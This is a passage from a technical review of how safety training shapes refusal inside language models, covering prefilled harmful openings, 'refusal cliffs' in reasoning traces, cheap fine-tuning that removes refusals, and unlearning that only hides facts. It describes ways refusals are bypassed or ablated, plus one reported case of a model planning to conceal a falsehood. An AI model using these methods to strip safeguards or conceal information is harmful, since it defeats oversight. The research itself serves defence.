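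Models can still refuse after they have started a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) restored refusal partway through a harmful answer by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model's internal state clearly separated harmful answers from harmless ones at the inserted marker, but not at the last word the model had written. Safety training may have tied refusal to the place where replies begin, so that the ordinary words of an answer rarely trigger it.

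### Training a model to recover

If the missing practice is the problem, developers can supply it. Qi and colleagues took a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$, and trained Llama 2 7B to produce the refusal from there by minimising

$$-\log \pi(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

In half of the cases $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. A training example for the bleach-and-ammonia request might read "Sparkling counters in half the I cannot help with this". Neither people nor the model would normally write such incoherent text. The researchers also included harmless instructions paired with the model's original replies, so that it would keep answering such instructions as before.

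The training reduced the share of harmful continuations from 42–57% to 3–5% when replies already began with a harmful opening of 5 to 40 tokens. It also increased the divergence from the base model at later tokens. Protection improved less completely against two methods that the training hadn't imitated. The success rate of automatically optimised prompts fell from 36.5% to 18.4%, and that of repeated sampling with varied settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. General helpfulness fell slightly, with judges preferring the model's replies to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. Deliberate further training on harmful examples could still undo the protection.

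Lyu and colleagues argue that depth alone is not enough, because a model can be drawn back into a harmful answer even after it has begun to refuse. They compared training Llama 2 7B on ordinary refusals, on recovery after a harmful opening, and with their own method. Their method tried a harmful passage at 32 random points in a refusal, picked the point where the model was most inclined to continue the passage, and trained the model to return to the refusal from there. The table shows the share of harmful replies when the test passages were 25 to 100 tokens long.

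| Training | Harmful passage at the start | Harmful passage inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3–84.3% | 76.6–85.8% |
| Recovery after a harmful opening | 3.8–20.9% | 18.4–34.3% |
| Recovery from the hardest point | 6.5–21.2% | 2.7–5.9% |

Learning to recover from a harmful opening only partly helps models recover from harmful passages that appear later. Each method works best on the situation used in its training, so the models may be learning to recover from particular kinds of disruption rather than to avoid harmful content in general.

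Other training methods can also reach later tokens. Bach and colleagues lowered the scores of the base model's most likely tokens, and harmful continuations fell from 23% to 0.5% in Llama 2 and from 86% to 44% in Qwen2.5 7B. Qi and colleagues' recovery training did almost as well on Llama 2 (0.8%). Bach and colleagues' result is only weak evidence for the distance account, because pushing a model away from its base version at every token could reduce harmful answers whatever had made the original training shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used preference training in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100, its measure of how strongly training suppresses the words of an unsafe reply rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. "Suppression" here means only that the words became less likely in the output, however the layers produced that change.

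A model with recovery training would be a good subject for a test of late suppression. When it breaks off an advertisement after "half the", the next word is likely to be present in the middle layers, because the advertisement so far is in the model's context. Researchers could track that word's score through the layers at the token where the refusal begins. If the score rose and then fell more steeply than the scores of unrelated words, late layers would probably be suppressing a continuation that had already formed. The result would apply only to refusals that interrupt an answer, since a refusal at the first token could work differently.

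### Deciding before answering

In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that a few early tokens settle the outcome, much as the first sentence of the reasoning does in some reasoning models. They therefore have their model begin with a short assessment of what the user is trying to do and an explicit decision, such as "comply" or "refuse", before it replies. They designed this for conversations in which a user spreads a harmful request over several harmless-looking messages.

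Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B were trained by reinforcement learning, with the reward applied only to the last turn of each conversation. In one version, a simple rule checked whether the defender's decision matched the conversation's known label, harmful or harmless, and whether a reply followed. In the other, a separate model judged the reply, and the defender could also choose to redirect the user safely.

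| | Safe replies | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | Conversation quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 6.20 |
| Llama, rule | 90.4% | 20.4% | 5.86 |
| Llama, judge | 92.9% | 21.6% | 5.21 |
| Qwen, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 6.08 |
| Qwen, rule | 93.4% | 26.4% | 7.36 |
| Qwen, judge | 87.6% | 16.8% | 6.96 |

The rise in wrongly refused requests is a substantial drawback. On a second test of harmless requests, refusals by the rule-trained Qwen rose from 15.6% to 56.8%. Scores for general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. Without any training, instructing Llama to use the three-part format raised its share of safe replies only to 66.3% with the rule version's instructions and 60.5% with the judge version's, so most of the gain in Llama came from training. In Qwen, the instructions alone raised the share to 71.8% and 71.1%, more than half of the total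 gain.

The written decision appears to control the reply rather than just describe it. When Ma and colleagues replaced the decision with "refuse", even untrained models gave a safe reply every time. When they replaced it with "comply", the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained ones were still far safer, so training had also affected the reply itself. Removing the decision line from the format did more damage than removing the assessment. On conversations written by human testers, the model without a decision line did worse than the original model with no defence.

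The divergence between the trained and untrained models now spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision rather than at the first token, and then faded. Protection faded similarly as more harmful text followed a decision to refuse. The trained Llama resisted short passages well and longer ones less well, while the trained Qwen did little better than the untrained version on long passages.

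The model is designed to decide whether to refuse before it writes any of the answer, so the diversion is early in terms of token position. But its layers could still be preparing the answer while it writes the assessment. The J-lens might show whether words specific to the harmful answer are present just before the decision. If they were, and they disappeared once the model had written "refuse", the decision would have stopped an answer already forming, but it would have done so across tokens rather than across layers.

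## Reasoning models, where the refusal itself can be suppressed

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called a trace, before it answers. A refusal could therefore form as the model begins the trace, at any point during it, or as the model moves from the trace to the answer. A refusal that forms early also has to last until the answer begins, and several studies describe models in which it seems to disappear before then.

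Traces can also contain the material that a refusal withholds. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, collected 5,000 traces and answers from four small open models. In one example, Qwen3 8B outlined ways to get around a drug test in its trace, then declined to give them in its answer. The suppression here happened across tokens, not necessarily across layers. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, found the opposite pattern, a safe-looking trace with a harmful answer, in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and the data.

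### A drop at the end of the trace

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe on last-layer states at the final token before the answer to predict whether a model was about to refuse. They then applied it to every token of the prompt and the reasoning trace. In models that often gave harmful answers, the predicted probability of refusal rose, levelled off about as high as in safer models, and then fell abruptly over the last few tokens of the trace. Yin and colleagues call this fall the refusal cliff. It was larger in deeper layers, and cutting the trace short made it smaller and made refusals more common. Safer models showed little or no cliff.

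The cliff occurs at a fixed marker that closes every trace. Because the marker is always the same, the drop in score must come from information earlier in the text, which attention heads bring in. Yin and colleagues ran the probe separately on each head's output at the cliff. A few heads, scattered through the deeper layers, lowered the score markedly, and the researchers named them refusal suppression heads. Switching off 3% of heads cut the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. In one of the tests, two distilled DeepSeek models had originally given harmful answers to about 32% of the requests.

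This looks like late suppression in reverse, because it is late in both senses and the refusal is suppressed. But the probe gives a single number, which falls whether a head weakens a refusal or strengthens an answer, so these heads could be part of response selection. The result for harmful answers is also hard to interpret, because Yin and colleagues treat every reply that isn't harmful as a refusal. They warn that removing many heads can garble the text, and a garbled reply would count as a success. It would help to know how many harmless requests the edited models refused and how many of their replies made sense.

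Yin and colleagues also used the cliff to choose training data, picking the 700 examples with the largest drops from a set of about 40,000. Training the two DeepSeek models on those alone reduced harmful answers to 5.0% and 3.0%, compared with 2.5% and 1.0% after training on the full set. The cliff may well identify useful examples, but the obvious test would be a comparison with 700 examples chosen at random.

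### A drop at the first token

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found a loss at the other end of the trace. They compared three distilled DeepSeek models with ordinary chat models from the same families. In each ordinary model, they identified attention heads that support refusal and used them to derive a direction $v_\ell$ for each layer. They then measured how far the states at each token $t$ pointed along these directions, averaged over the $L$ layers:

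$$S_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} h_{\ell,t} \cdot v_\ell$$

While reading a harmful request, the distilled models had values fairly close to those of the ordinary models. At the first token they generated, their values dropped sharply, while the ordinary models' values stayed high. Yang and colleagues call this drop "onset refusal collapse".

The size of the collapse poorly predicts how often a model gives harmful answers. On a normalised scale, the gap between the distilled and the ordinary model widened by 189% for the 8B model based on Llama and by only 20% for the 7B model based on Qwen. Yet the Qwen-based model gave harmful answers to 49.20% of the requests in StrongREJECT, a standard safety test, compared with 37.38% for the Llama-based model.

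Nearly all the traces began with "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse. In the logit lens, these words rose through the ranking in the deep layers while "I" and "Sorry" fell, whether or not a refusal followed. At the last layer, "Okay" had 55% of the probability and "Alright" 45%, leaving almost nothing for "I". These models seem to start traces with "Okay" by default. The refusal signal in the Llama-based model also dropped on harmless requests, so format probably explains part of the collapse.

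Even so, changing the opening made a large difference. Yang and colleagues forced the trace to begin with the word "Safety", or with an eight-token phrase about thinking of safety first. They also trained an artificial token and placed it between the prompt and the trace.

| Opening | Harmful answers, Qwen-based 7B | Harmful answers, Llama-based 8B | Harmless requests refused, 7B | Harmless requests refused, 8B |
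|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 49.20% | 37.38% | 13.2% | 5.2% |
| "Safety" | 20.13% | 4.47% | not reported | not reported |
| Eight-token phrase | 24.60% | 10.54% | 38.0% | 22.4% |
| Trained token | 4.8% | 2.2% | 37.2% | 11.6% |

With the trained token, wrongly refused requests more than doubled in the Llama-based model and nearly tripled in the Qwen-based one. The one-word opening's effect on wrongful refusals is unknown, so its low rate of harmful answers may be partly due to the model refusing more requests of every kind.

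Position mattered a great deal. A token trained in the same way but placed at the front of the prompt left harmful answers at 64.9% and 41.9%, worse than no token at all. "Safety" might work by restoring the lost refusal signal, by giving the trace a subject, or by displacing "Okay", and the experiment doesn't show which. Forcing an unrelated opening word would separate these effects. Adding the refusal directions directly at the first token reduced harmful answers to 15.02% and 7.35%, which is better evidence that the signal itself matters.

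The effect of "Okay" also varies between models. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that beginning a reply with "okay" made two Qwen3 base models refuse fewer unsafe requests but helped OLMo refuse selectively.

### How much the trace decides

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested whether the trace affects the outcome. The researchers gave four open models 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, generating five traces for each request and five answers for each trace. In all four models, answers varied less when the trace was fixed than when it was not, which indicates that the trace affects the outcome.

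The researchers then chose 32 requests per model for which the trace clearly decided the outcome, and regenerated the rest of the response from longer and longer portions of the trace. In the Llama-based DeepSeek model, the first sentence often decided the outcome. For one request, a first sentence that treated the question as the model's own puzzle led to compliance in nearly all of 15 continuations (an average score of 0.98 out of 1), while one that described someone asking the question led to refusal every time. The same two sentences had almost the same effect on the Qwen-based model, which DeepSeek had distilled from the same teacher. The researchers selected requests where the trace mattered, so these results show that one sentence can decide the outcome, but not how often this happens in general.

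Both of those sentences began with "Okay, so". In such cases the first token alone can't have determined the outcome. Forcing "Safety" in its place probably works by changing the sentence that follows.

A trace can also help maintain a refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests that the Llama-based DeepSeek model refused and steered its internal states away from refusal. The steered model complied with 39% of the requests when it kept its original trace, 70% when it had no trace, and 94% when it wrote a new one. Without steering, the model complied with 48% when given the traces it had written under steering. So the trace accounts for much of the decision, and the internal states account for some of it separately.

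Weng and colleagues tracked harm recognition and refusal writing (how strongly a module pushes towards refusal words) through the reasoning traces of six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Probes could detect harm throughout, though less well inside the trace than at either end. Refusal writing by the MLP modules stayed weak a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the trace, then jumped to a median of 16.76 at the start of the answer. With reasoning switched off, it was 13.94 at the same point, so the jump doesn't depend on a trace. The jump also appeared with three other word lists, which the researchers tried on two of the models.

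This timeline shows when the model writes a refusal, which may be long after the refusal is determined. In the middle of a trace, the next word is unlikely to be "sorry" whether or not the model will refuse. Even a sentence such as "This is dangerous, so the answer should decline" would barely change the writing score.

Another experiment by Weng and colleagues suggests that the reasoning trace has usually determined whether the model will refuse before the answer begins. They copied attention outputs from a harmful request into a matching harmless one just before the answer, and counted how many of 100 harmless requests the model then refused. With reasoning off, refusals rose from 14 to 58 in Gemma 4 12B and from 11 to 39 in Qwen3 8B. With reasoning on, they rose only from 8 to 9 and from 7 to 9. In a third model, Qwen3.5 9B, refusals hardly changed in either mode.

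### Where the findings agree and where they conflict

Most of these results could describe a single response. Suppose a distilled model receives the bleach-and-ammonia request. It registers the danger as it reads, then writes "Okay" because its traces always start that way. The rest of the first sentence treats the advertisement either as a task to carry out or as something a user has asked for, and that framing makes either refusal or compliance much more likely. The danger stays readable throughout the trace, but refusal words get little support until the answer is due, when the model turns the trace's conclusion into the answer's first word.

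The measurements of refusal itself are harder to reconcile.

| | Start of the trace | Middle of the trace | Start of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal probe (Yin and colleagues), models that often fail | Rising | High | Drops sharply |
| Refusal directions (*First Token Matters*), distilled models | Drops sharply | Lower than with the trained token | Not reported |
| Refusal writing (Weng and colleagues), Qwen models | Weaker than at the answer | Weak | Strong |
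| Harm probe (Weng and colleagues), Qwen models | Readable | Readable, but weaker | Readable |

The Llama-based DeepSeek model appears in the first two rows. If the probe is right, the model's intention to refuse lasts for most of the trace and disappears at the end, but if the refusal directions are right, much of it is already gone by the first token.

The probe's training data may explain the conflict. The probe learned to separate refusals of harmful requests from compliant responses to harmless ones, which it could do by detecting harm alone. The high plateau could therefore be harm recognition, which Weng and colleagues also found throughout the trace. At the final token, where Yin and colleagues trained the probe, the last layer is preparing the first word of the answer, and the probe may detect that word instead. The cliff would then mark where the probe switches from measuring harm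 to measuring refusal, and no refusal would have been suppressed. Training a probe only on harmful requests, some refused and some answered, would show whether the plateau remains.

Readings at single tokens are also noisy. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues tried to predict harmful answers in this way, the probability changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. Averaging over many requests would reduce this noise, but selecting training examples by the size of their cliff relies on readings from individual requests.

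*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) gives a small example of a model recognising harm without forming a refusal that could be suppressed. It used a readout that expresses a medical model's internal states in words. Safety concerns appeared while the model was reading 11 of 14 requests that it refused, and none of 20 harmless ones. They also appeared in all six harmful requests that it answered, but signs of refusal, which normally emerged as the answer began, never did. If failures in other models are like this, there may have been no refusal to suppress, just as there may have been no harmful answer to suppress under early diversion.

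The results also appear to conflict on whether traces help or hurt. Removing the trace made refusals easier to overturn in *Beyond a Single Direction*, but shortening it made refusals more common in Yin and colleagues' experiments. The choice of requests probably explains the difference. The steering experiment used only requests that the model already refused, so their traces supported refusal. Yin and colleagues studied models that often fail, and a trace leading to a harmful answer does less damage if it ends early.

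### Suppression without a safety motive

The deep layers served no safety function when they raised "Okay" above "Sorry". This change in ranks shows that a refusal can lead in earlier layers and be overtaken in later ones, though it doesn't prove that the later layers actively suppress it.

An instruction about format can also suppress a refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions about hazardous subjects, which it mostly refused. When the model was told to answer with a single letter, the probability that its response opened with a refusal fell from about 0.5 to 0.05. In multiple-choice questions, where that probability was below 0.01, removing the attention heads that promote the letter raised it to about 0.05. The letter had partly been outcompeting the refusal, as response selection would predict. However, removing the heads restored only part of the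 refusal probability, and less of it in Qwen3 8B.

Models also override correct answers. In some traces from *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the model reasoned its way to the right option but then followed a misleading hint in the prompt and answered with the wrong letter. In one trace, GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, planned not to mention in its answer that the suggested option was false.

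Late layers and late tokens therefore seem to promote whatever fits that point in the text, such as a letter, a conventional opening or agreement with a hint. This can suppress refusals and correct answers as well as harmful answers, so late suppression is not specific to safety even where it does occur.

Reasoning models also make late suppression harder to test for. The test doesn't work at the first token of the trace, because that token is "Okay" whatever the model later does. By the first token of the answer, the trace may already contain the harmful content, in which case finding that content in the middle layers would show only that the model picked it up from the trace.

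### Evidence from larger models

Most of the models in these experiments have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and many are distilled. DeepSeek trained its distilled models on about 800,000 samples from R1 and documented no separate safety training for them. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites work showing that distilled reasoning models refuse fewer harmful requests than the models they started from. The cliff and the collapse may occur because later training partly overwrote the refusal training. Distillation alone doesn't explain this, since Qwen3 8B is also distilled and gave harmful answers to only 5.8% of the StrongREJECT requests.

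GPT-OSS-20B is probably closer to a frontier model, because OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning and taught it to reason about safety policies in its trace. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found that its outcomes settled gradually over the trace rather than in the first sentence. The researchers warn that findings from distilled models may not transfer. Refusal in GPT-OSS-20B also seems to be spread more widely. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found that removing a refusal direction taken from the end of the prompt overturned only 4% of refusals, and removing one taken from the end of the trace overturned none. Removing a direction averaged over the whole trace eliminated 88% of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* had more success with a similar method, so it is unclear how resistant the model is.

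Nobody appears to have reported a refusal cliff or an onset collapse in a frontier model. Outside researchers can't look for one in proprietary models because they don't have access to the internal states or the unaltered reasoning traces, so the public evidence is limited to behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026), a mid-range model, reports that it refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. The card also mentions a minor regression in resistance to replies that someone else has begun for the model. The opening of a response evidently still matters in a much more capable model, but these tests can't show whether a refusal formed inside the model and was then lost.

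## What safety training leaves in place, and how easily it is undone

Later training can weaken a model's refusals, as it may have done in some distilled reasoning models. This would be easy to explain if safety training left harmful abilities intact and only kept them out of the output. Early evidence for that idea came from work on offensive language.

### A detour around toxic neurons

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, to avoid toxic text. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Before the training, they looked for the neurons that promote toxicity. An MLP module's output is a sum over its neurons:

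$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Here $k_i$ determines which states activate neuron $i$, $v_i$ is what the neuron adds to the residual stream, and $f$ is close to zero for most negative inputs. Lee and colleagues picked the 128 neurons whose $v_i$ were closest in direction to a toxicity probe.

DPO cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but barely changed the weights, including those of the toxic neurons. Many tiny changes in earlier MLP modules added up to an offset that shifted the residual stream away from the states that activate those neurons. When Lee and colleagues multiplied $k_i$ by ten in just seven toxic neurons, the score rose back to 0.458.

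Lee and colleagues applied the logit lens to 295 prompts that had originally led GPT-2 to produce a particular swear word. After DPO, the layers that used to promote the word promoted it far less. This result resembles the blocked-input model of stopping more than late suppression, under which those layers would have promoted the word as before and later layers would have suppressed it. However, GPT-2 was only continuing text, so the experiment involved no request to recognise or refuse.

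In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) revised this account using four models. They set the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity and left the rest of the model unchanged. This produced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral 7B and about 3% or less in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons, roughly half of which pushed towards toxicity and half away from it. Setting every group of neurons that pushed away from toxicity to its post-DPO activity reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two of the models, but reproduced only about 85% of DPO's effect in Llama.

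The bypass therefore seems real, but a few toxic neurons explain little of it. The seven-neuron result came from making neurons ten times as sensitive rather than restoring their original activity, so it shows that those neurons can produce toxicity, but not that DPO worked mainly by silencing them.

Safety training also changes more than refusal. Orgad and colleagues found that it makes the weights behind harmful responses easier to separate from those behind ordinary abilities. From the DPO stage onwards, they could remove weights to impair harmful responses with little loss of usefulness, even after disabling refusal. The separation was clearer in larger models and didn't appear in Mistral 7B Instruct, which had no explicit safety training.

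Refusals are also easy to remove. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that further training on ten examples, costing under $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo respond to nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples can't have taught the model much about so many subjects, so it must already have had the knowledge. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) points out that a model may also still recognise harm after such training. But having the knowledge doesn't mean the model had prepared an answer, so none of this shows that refusals had been blocking one. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly cautions that finding refusal in a few components doesn't mean safety as a whole is a filter added onto the model.

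### Knowledge that unlearning hides

Unlearning methods train a model to stop producing particular facts. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested whether the facts were still in the model. At each layer of an unlearned model, they trained a new output step to produce the "forgotten" answers from that layer's state. They trained on 80% of the questions and tested on the other 20%.

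One question asked when a television presenter had hosted Elton John's stag party. The correct answer is 2005. After three unlearning methods, Llama 2 7B answered 2004, 2001 and 2000 respectively. The new output step, applied to the layer three below the last, gave 2005 in all three cases.

No layer has to suppress an answer for this to happen. Suppose the answer varies along a direction $v$ in the final state, and every token's output direction $u_w$ has the same product with it:

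$$u_w \cdot v = \lambda \quad \text{for every token } w$$

Moving along $v$ then raises every token's score equally, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. The answer is present in the state, but the output step can't use it. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that if the products differ from $\lambda$ by at most $\varepsilon$, the information about the answer that reaches the output is at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the signal along $v$. An answer recovered from a refusing model could likewise be unusable by the output step, rather than pushed down by a late layer.

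The new output step may have learned some of the facts itself, because it trained on questions about the same material. Repeating the procedure on a model that had never seen the material would show how much this contributed. Brief retraining provides a separate check. One method had cut a model's score on a 0–100 measure of how closely it reproduced news articles from 56.3 to 0.3, and 75 training steps on a small part of the material brought the score back to 41.5. Some of that increase was new learning, since the test also covered the retraining passages. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, also found that models that retained more information about the forgotten data were more vulnerable to attempts to reconstruct it.

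Unlearning may be a better example of late suppression than refusal. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that unlearning barely changed the states in the first two-thirds of the layers. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026), a model that underwent unlearning at layer 30 was still 86.0% accurate on what it was supposed to forget. The paper attributes this to earlier layers having already retrieved the knowledge. But many unlearning methods train directly against the words of a known answer, whereas refusal training mostly teaches a different reply.

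*TULIP* (2026) tests whether an answer has already formed by a model's middle layers. It takes a middle-layer state from a model that has learned certain facts and puts it into a model that has never seen them. If the second model produces the right word, the state must have contained it, because that model's later layers couldn't have supplied it. The paper concludes that the word had fully formed by an intermediate layer.

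The same design could test refusals. Researchers would teach invented "hazardous" facts to one copy of a model and train it to refuse questions about them. They would then move its middle-layer state during a refusal into a copy that had neither the facts nor the refusal training. If the second copy began to give the correct answer, the refusing model must have prepared it.

### Two training histories behind the same refusals

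Two models that refuse equally often may differ internally because of what they learned earlier. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DANGERLENS* with Qwen1.5 models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They gave one copy of each model safety training on 1,000 requests paired with safe replies, and trained a second copy on harmful replies to the same requests before giving it the same safety training. They ran the procedure three times at each size.

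Both copies ended up refusing almost everything. On 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, average rates of harmful answers were below 0.5% for every version. Yang and colleagues then trained both copies on harmful replies again and compared how far the rates rose. If $R(q)$ is a model's rate after $q$ harmful examples, their measure of extra susceptibility is

$$H(q) = \bigl[R(q) - R(0)\bigr]_{\text{exposed}} - \bigl[R(q) - R(0)\bigr]_{\text{direct}}$$

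Before this last step, Yang and colleagues read the intermediate layers with the J-lens, which ranks the words a state would make the model more likely to produce, now or later. They used 800 other prompts, 100 for each of eight kinds of hazard, and recorded the top 20 words at the first word of each reply and a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through it. Another language model judged whether each recorded word named something concretely harmful and relevant to the prompt, and then what role it played. They counted words for a harmful goal or a means of achieving it, but not words for recognising or preventing harm. They then averaged the counts over the four positions and over layers between 45% and 90% of the model's depth.

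| Model size | Extra harmful words per list of 20 | Extra susceptibility after 200 examples | Extra susceptibility after 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.07 | 6.7 points | 2.7 points |
| 4B | 0.11 | 12.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 7B | 0.07 | 4.1 points | 5.7 points |

The largest average gap, 0.106 in the 4B model, is one extra harmful word in every nine or ten lists. The gap in that model was widest at a layer near the middle, where it was one extra word in every four lists. The gap was reversed for one of the eight hazards at 0.5B and for two at 7B.

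The result also depends on the lens. Yang and colleagues compared lenses in one run per model size. The J-lens gaps were 0.111, 0.121 and 0.100, while the logit-lens gaps were −0.006, 0.052 and 0.035, so the logit lens showed no gap at 0.5B. Human raters checked 110 words that the judging model had rated as clearly harmful and agreed with the rating for 97% of them, but they didn't check the roles it assigned.

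The extra susceptibility was clearest at 4B, where 200 examples raised the rate of harmful answers to 44.8% in the exposed copy and 32.9% in the other. At 7B the rates were 47.3% and 43.3%, and each varied by more than 7 points between runs.

The training schedule probably explains part of the result. The harmful stage updated the weights after every 4 examples and the safety stage after every 64, so the harmful stage made 250 updates and the safety stage about 16, at the same learning rate. It isn't surprising that so few safety updates left traces of the harmful training. Every stage also used the same 1,000 requests, so only the exposed copy had already been through the harmful training when it was given at the end. That copy may have returned to harmful answers faster partly because it was relearning familiar examples. Giving the other copy an equally long first stage on harmless replies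 would help separate the effect of harmful content from that of extra training.

Even so, the experiment is reasonable evidence that a trace of earlier training can remain behind matched refusals after safety training. It doesn't show that the model had a complete answer ready when it refused. In one example, the 4B model declined a request with "phishing" present in 5 of its 72 lists, and after 200 harmful examples it used the word in a harmful reply to the same request. Yang and colleagues chose such examples because the words matched, and the word could reflect the topic or stored knowledge rather than a prepared answer. The judging model assigned the word a role from the prompt and the word alone, so the role doesn't show how the refusing model was using it. Yang and colleagues also describe a test of whether a larger gap for a hazard predicts greater susceptibility to it, but give no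 result.

### How the training method shapes refusal

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* compares three ways of teaching base models to refuse. The first is plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The second, reasoning-augmented SFT, adds written reasoning before each safety decision. The third, ORPO, learns from pairs of better and worse replies, as DPO does. The table gives the share of adversarial WildJailbreak requests that led to harmful answers and the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model refused.

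| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5%, 6.0% | 59.1%, 0.4% | 51.2%, 17.2% |
| SFT | 47.8%, 59.6% | 44.2%, 36.0% | 35.3%, 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.3%, 42.8% | 38.6%, 0.8% | 36.6%, 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8%, 34.4% | 3.4%, 31.6% | 18.8%, 32.0% |

ORPO did best against adversarial requests in all three models, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The SFT methods used 16,000 harmless examples and 4,000 safety ones, while ORPO used 11,179 pairs that apparently all came from the safety data. This difference in training data could explain some of ORPO's resistance and some of its wrongful refusals.

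The researchers measured how concentrated refusal was by patching individual components and scoring their effects as described earlier. In Llama, reasoning-augmented SFT concentrated most of the effect in a single MLP module at layer 31, which scored 0.90 out of 1, while ORPO spread it over several MLP modules. After plain SFT, the strongest component was an attention head that worked against refusal (−0.33). In Gemma, plain SFT and ORPO spread the effect fairly evenly, with every component tested scoring between 0.24 and 0.47, while reasoning-augmented SFT spread it unevenly. In Qwen, MLP modules had the largest effects regardless of training method.

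Whether refusal appears concentrated or spread across layers also depends on the measure. In the reasoning versions of Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless states grew gradually across the layers, which suggests that refusal is spread out, even though patching traced much of Llama's refusal to one module.

The steering tests mostly measured whether refusal could be strengthened, so a model that "resists steering" here is hard to correct rather than hard to attack. Steering single attention heads didn't work well in any of the models. It hardly reduced harmful answers in the SFT version of Gemma, perhaps because the other heads compensated, and it produced repetitive text in the SFT version of Llama. Steering whole layers left Gemma's general knowledge almost unchanged but damaged Llama's, reducing the SFT version's accuracy from 35.5% to zero.

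Steering whole layers worked better at the layers where harmful and harmless states differed most than at those where patching had the largest effect. In the reasoning version of Gemma, steering the first group, layers 22 to 26, cut harmful answers by 18.8 percentage points, while steering the second group, mostly higher layers, cut them by 5.8 points. If recognition at the lower layers feeds refusal at the higher ones, strengthening recognition early gives later layers more chance to respond to it.

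### Repairs and the failures they assume

HARC is a training method based on the assumption that models often recognise harm but fail to turn that recognition into a refusal. *HARC* describes three kinds of disguised request that got past Llama 3.1 8B. Before the reply began, the first kind weakened the refusal signal, the second weakened the harm signal, and the third weakened both. With the first two kinds, both signals returned strongly while the model was writing the harmful reply, but by then it had already committed to answering.

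HARC tries to make the signals rise together. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosines between the model's states and its harmfulness and refusal directions. For a harmful request, the training minimises

$$\max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

with $m = 0.5$, so there is a penalty whenever either cosine is below 0.5. For harmless requests, any positive cosine incurs a penalty. A similar penalty covers the first 32 tokens of the reply, and other terms teach explicit refusals and keep harmless replies close to the original model's. Nothing in the formula makes refusal depend on recognition, since each term can be satisfied separately. But after training, the two directions were much more similar in the layers that HARC had targeted.

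Circuit breakers train a model so that its internal states during harmful answers move away from those the original model would have had. The assumption is that a harmful answer has to pass through recognisable states, and that disrupting these will stop the answer however the request got past the refusal. RepBend, a related method, pushes such states away across a wide band of layers.

Latent adversarial training assumes that small internal disturbances can knock a model out of refusing. During training, an adversary looks for the disturbance $\delta$ to the hidden state $h$ that does most harm, and the model learns to behave safely in spite of it:

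$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta,\, h + \delta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\mathcal{L}$ for its error. *HARC* mentions this method but doesn't include it in its comparison. The unlearning repair from Reisizadeh and colleagues also uses an adversary, a probe that tries to recover the forgotten content. In the news test, it limited the score after 75 steps of retraining to 26.8, compared with 39.5 to 78.9 for other methods.

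The table shows results from *HARC* for four kinds of disguised request. The attack score runs from 0 (the model always declines) to 1 (it fully complies), and capability is the average score on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming, instruction-following and conversation.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: attack score | Harmless requests refused | Capability | Qwen2.5 7B: attack score | Harmless requests refused | Capability |
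|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.668 | 0.632 | 9.1% | 0.714 |
| DPO | 0.067 | 48.8% | 0.645 | 0.324 | 16.5% | 0.703 |
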